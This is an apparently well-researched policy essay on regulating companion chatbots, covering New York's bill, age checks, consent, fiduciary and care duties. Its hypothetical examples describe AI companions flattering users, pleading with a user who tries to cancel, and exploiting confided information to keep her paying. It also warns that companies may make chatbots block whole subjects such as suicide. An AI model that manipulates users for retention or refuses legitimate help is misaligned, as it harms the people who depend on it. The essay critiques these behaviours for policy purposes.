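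The state's best reply may be that it is regulating a product. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. If other courts agree, New York could regulate how a companion chatbot talks to users much as it regulates the design of a toy. But they may not, because people also have a right to receive information, and a chatbot's answers about history or medicine resemble the contents of a book.

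Courts would probably uphold the bans on some of the twelve features but not others. A chatbot that tells a child it is human makes a false statement on behalf of a commercial service, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial speech. States can also keep sexually explicit material from minors. The bans on personal opinions and flattery are the most vulnerable to challenge, because both cover true and harmless statements. The bill has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down the ban on flattery, the other bans can remain in force.

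### Age checks

Under the law, an operator may provide the twelve features only to someone whose age it has checked by a permitted method and who is not known to be a minor. Adults who haven't had their age checked therefore get the restricted chatbot too.

Companies may accept a user's statement that they are under 18, but not a user's claim to be an adult. Unless other state regulations on age checks apply, companies must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without a government identity document or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. They may use the information only to determine whether a user is a minor, and must normally delete it immediately afterwards.

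These are sensible precautions, but they don't remove the objection to age checks. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and debts partly because nobody asks who they are. Some will distrust any check, however well the state designs it, and the check will wrongly fail others. In a hypothetical example, a service has 900 adult users and 100 minors, and its software misclassifies 10% of the adults and 5% of the minors.

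| | Adults, of 900 | Minors, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the unrestricted chatbot | 810 | 5 |
| Gets the restricted chatbot | 90 | 95 |

The 90 adults would need another way to prove their age. The operator probably wouldn't be liable for the five minors, because it used a permitted method and didn't know their age. If the state demanded stricter software to catch those five, more adults would fail.

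The harm to the 90 adults depends on which features they lose. Few people planning a holiday would miss sexually explicit replies or encouragement to keep secrets, but many people would miss a chatbot that remembers their knee injury when it suggests exercises. Free speech law may also limit age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld them for pornographic websites because states may keep that material from minors. It is much less clear that a state may make adults prove their age before a chatbot can give them an opinion on a novel.

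For adults, the bill therefore works much like an opt-in rule, which protects more people than the EU's off switch would. But the company may urge users to verify their age, and its chatbot could end every conversation by saying that it would remember them tomorrow if they did. The bill also doesn't forbid the chatbot from flattering users who have verified their age.

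## Where does consent still protect people?

Under New York's law, adults who have proved their age can still use a chatbot that flatters them. Defenders of consent think adults should have this choice, and their best arguments don't depend on anyone reading a notice.

### What bans could take away

About 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026) by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which does research for Virginia's legislature. These users want different things. A widower may want a chatbot that speaks warmly of his wife, while a law student may want one that criticizes every sentence of an essay. A single rule about warmth would suit one of them badly, and both know more about their own lives than a legislator does.

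*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank ITIF, extends this argument to families. Ambrose writes that what harms one child may be valuable for another, so parents should have tools to set time limits, restrict rewards and reduce flattery. She also proposes a "child flag", a setting in a phone's operating system that tells apps the user is underage. A parent would set it once per device, and adults would not have to prove their age.

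Ambrose also opposes restrictions on sycophancy, because affirming language is the reason many people use chatbots. But the fact that people enjoy flattery is weak evidence that they have chosen well, since the flattery may have helped create that preference.

Her argument about lost help is stronger. Shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice. If the law defines harm loosely, companies may protect themselves by blocking whole subjects, such as suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. Suppose 1,000 teenagers tell a chatbot that they feel worthless, and its replies comfort 950 of them and seriously harm one. The harmed teenager's family can sue, but if the company makes the chatbot end all such conversations, the 950 who lose that comfort have no claim.

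Whoever decides which replies are harmful also gains some control over what people can discuss. Ambrose warns that this power would go either to governments or to companies afraid of being sued. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms are also trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's SB 243 after legislators changed it at the industry's request, adding exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

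This is a serious objection to rules about subjects or opinions, but it is much weaker against a rule that a chatbot must let people leave, because that rule gives nobody power over ideas. JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features rather than content. But it also reports a concern that users may have a constitutional right to hear what a chatbot says, which could limit design rules too.

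Ambrose expects people to click through warning labels unread, as they do with cookie banners. Her case therefore depends on settings, and busy parents may overlook those too. She also opposes requiring companies to keep logs of children's chats for parents, because some parents don't have their child's interests at heart and older teenagers need privacy. So a parent's permission protects a child only if the parent uses it for the child's benefit.

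### Requests that people can answer

Consent works best when the request is specific, comes at the moment of use and concerns a practice the person already understands. Suppose a user asks for a snack recipe and mentions a peanut allergy, and the chatbot asks whether to remember the allergy. The user can see the question and why it matters. If they refuse, they only have to do some retyping later. If they agree, the stored fact stays the same, and storing it doesn't affect their judgement. The request meets all five conditions for protective consent, provided that the user can delete the fact as easily as they saved it. Access to a phone's camera for a single photo is similar, as is a request for blunt criticism of one essay.

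One of JCOTS's policy options would apply this idea to riskier features. The default chatbot would have limited sycophancy, no simulated empathy and no romantic or sexual conversation. Users could turn on the more intimate versions after creating an account, and could also choose whether the chatbot asks follow-up questions.

An opt-in rule is attractive partly because the evidence is incomplete. JCOTS finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although it considers the observed harms serious enough to act on. If the restriction turns out to be unnecessary, most adults will have needed only a few taps to turn the feature on, whereas a ban would have denied it to them altogether.

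The default still needs conduct rules to support it, because a chatbot could talk users out of it, as banks did with overdraft customers. JCOTS proposes a "friction-free exit" for all users, which would prohibit manipulative designs that make leaving harder than staying, but its options include no equivalent rule against coaxing people to turn a feature on.

### The coach that nags

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to remind him to run at seven every morning and to argue with him when he makes excuses. He wrote the request himself, so he was aware of it and understood it. He could have set an alarm instead. He also chose what the chatbot would nag him about, when and how, and he did so while calm, before the reminders or arguments could affect his judgement.

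Suppose a man asks a chatbot to keep pressing him even after he says no, because he knows he makes excuses at seven in the morning. An investigator who read only one morning's conversation, in which the chatbot keeps pressing a tired man who has refused, might think it was manipulative. But a general ban on pressing people after a refusal would take away a tool he had good reason to want.

His consent has limits, though. He wanted the chatbot to challenge excuses like "not today," but it should obey "stop these reminders" immediately, because that withdraws his consent. A button that always cancels the reminders would avoid any dispute over what he meant. He also never agreed to let the chatbot bring up his father's heart attack, which he mentioned in another conversation, or tell him that a premium plan would keep him motivated.

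The same request could be dangerous from someone with an eating disorder. That person may want the nagging just as clearly and ask for it just as calmly. A company can't diagnose every user, but it can train its chatbot to stop encouraging exercise when someone describes running 20 kilometres on almost no food. This limit would have to hold regardless of the user's instructions, because the illness may have produced them.

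### The companion that pleads

Suppose a woman starts using an AI romantic companion after reading a clear explanation of what it does. She is an adult, she enjoys it, and the choice hurts nobody else. Eight months later she tries to cancel her paid plan, and the companion tells her it can't bear to lose her.

Cancelling the plan ends a payment to a company, and she didn't agree to let the character interfere with that. The company might say she did, since lovers plead when someone leaves and an indifferent companion would make a poor romance. That argument has some force within the story, where she might well want a sad farewell scene.

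Her original consent also no longer meets the conditions it met at the start. On the first day she could refuse without losing anything, but refusing now means losing a relationship. She agreed to affection, and the company is using that affection to try to change her decision to leave. Her attachment may also affect how she judges the service. A clause warning that companions sometimes object to cancellation wouldn't fix this, because she would have read it before she became attached.

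She might even have asked the companion to talk her out of leaving, just as the man asked his coach to argue with him. But the coaching service earns nothing from an extra run, while the companion's owner earns money every month she stays. The company would be deciding how hard to push a customer to keep paying it. A practical rule would let her finish cancelling before the character can reply, and then have a farewell scene if she wants one.

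### Consent with limited legal force

Consent to the companion can therefore be good enough to permit the romance without permitting everything that follows from it. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, develops a similar idea for personal data. The law usually treats consent as a switch that makes a practice legitimate once a person agrees. Solove thinks that most privacy consent is a fiction, but he still doesn't want to abolish it. He proposes "murky consent", a weak licence that the person can revoke and that is valid only if the company meets four duties:

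- It must obtain consent appropriately. A notice may be enough when the risk is low, while riskier uses call for an opt-in, and the riskiest for warnings and delays that slow people down.
- It must not thwart people's reasonable expectations, whatever its privacy notice permits.
- It must be loyal, putting people's interests before its own.
- It must not expose people or society to unreasonable risk.

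Solove compares this to a supermarket, where people may buy unhealthy food but can't consent to tainted food. He also thinks improving consent can backfire, because a company with a documented "yes" may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that relies on a doubtful notice. The companion's owner could treat the woman's clear opt-in as permission to do more with her data.

Solove limits his argument to privacy, and one part of it applies poorly to chatbots. He wants companies to be permanently unsure whether the consent they obtain is valid, so that they use data cautiously. This caution rarely hurts anyone when it leads a company to collect less data, but it might lead a chatbot company to refuse to talk to a suicidal teenager. Regulators would therefore need to give clearer guidance about conversations than Solove wants them to give about data.

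### Loyalty to the user

Earlier proposals for online companies also included a duty of loyalty. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, develops the concept of an "information fiduciary". A fiduciary must act in another person's interests because that person depends on them. Balkin's definition, which Haupt (2020) quotes in *Platforms as Trustees*, covers people and businesses that take on special duties towards information they obtain through a relationship. Doctors, lawyers and accountants already owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty, and Balkin would impose such duties on companies like Facebook and Google.

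This would forbid a companion from using a customer's confessed guilt to keep her subscribed, since that turns her own information against her. It might not cover a plea that uses nothing she has confided. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). They propose a "no conflict" rule against companies that serve themselves at the expense of people's data and online experiences, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2020). Their later article, *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022), adds specific duties for situations where self-dealing is most tempting, including persuasion. Some proposals for AI companions already use a duty of loyalty against emotional dependence, sycophancy and "love bombing", according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight*.

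Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen doubt that this can work. They think the fiduciary model could fix "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary law (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021). In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they also fear that the idea encourages "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power and distracts from stronger regulation.

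The shareholder objection can be answered, because directors must obey the law even when it costs money, and investment managers owe loyalty to clients even though they have shareholders too. The business model objection is harder to answer. If a companion app's income depends on how long people stay, a court would have to decide how much of that time served the user. A ban on apps pleading with users who try to cancel is much easier to apply than a general duty of loyalty.

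Chatbot companies could also use consent to weaken a fiduciary duty to their users. Traditional fiduciary law lets clients accept some conflicts of interest once they know about them, as when a lawyer's client signs a waiver. A chatbot company could put such a waiver in its terms of service, so a statute would have to prevent users from waiving the core of the duty.

### The duty of care

A duty of care is less demanding than a duty of loyalty. It lets a company put its own interests first but requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the policy analyst Allie Maloney urges Congress to impose this duty on chatbot developers and operators to protect minors. These companies would have to evaluate their products for child safety and publish the results, and families could sue them.

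Maloney argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that Character.AI's technology will probably stay in use under licence after the company's bankruptcy. Families can already sue over a defective or negligent design, but Nonnecke (2026) points out in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that courts act only after someone has been harmed. She also thinks it unreasonable to expect parents to anticipate every new way a chatbot might manipulate their child.

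Ambrose objects that such duties are vague and invite expensive, frivolous lawsuits. Nonnecke replies that courts judge what a reasonable company would have done in the same position, so they would probably expect less of a start-up than of a large company. This addresses the concern about small firms better than the one about vagueness, which a narrower definition of harm would do more to reduce. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one California bill counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable in a reasonable child.

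The proposals leave users with different choices. Where a proposal doesn't settle who enforces it, the table gives the likely enforcer.

| Proposal | What users could still choose | What they could not waive | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's options | Whether to turn on romance, flattery or follow-up questions | An easy exit and a crisis protocol | The state attorney general |
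| Murky consent | Whether to allow a use of their data, and when to withdraw | The company's four duties | Regulators and courts |
| Information fiduciary | Whom to confide in, and about what | Care, confidentiality and loyalty in handling what they confide | Courts, or a regulator if a statute names one |
| Duty of loyalty | Which services and features to use | Protection from self-dealing, if the statute rules out waivers | Courts, or a regulator if a statute names one |
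| Duty of care for minors | Features that the company can make reasonably safe; adults' choices are unaffected | Reasonable precautions and safety tests | Courts, with help from published test results |

Enforcement is a weak point in all of them. JCOTS notes that state attorneys general often lack resources and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law. Solove warns that without rigorous enforcement, companies can reduce any duty to mechanical compliance.

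The duty of care would also not help the woman with the companion, because it protects only minors. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill that campaign groups published in January 2026, covers adults as well. It would require companies to obtain people's consent before training models on their chats, and would ban training on minors' chats altogether. It would also treat chatbots as products and set liability standards for the injuries they cause. An adult's consent to the use of their data would not by itself excuse a company that injured them.
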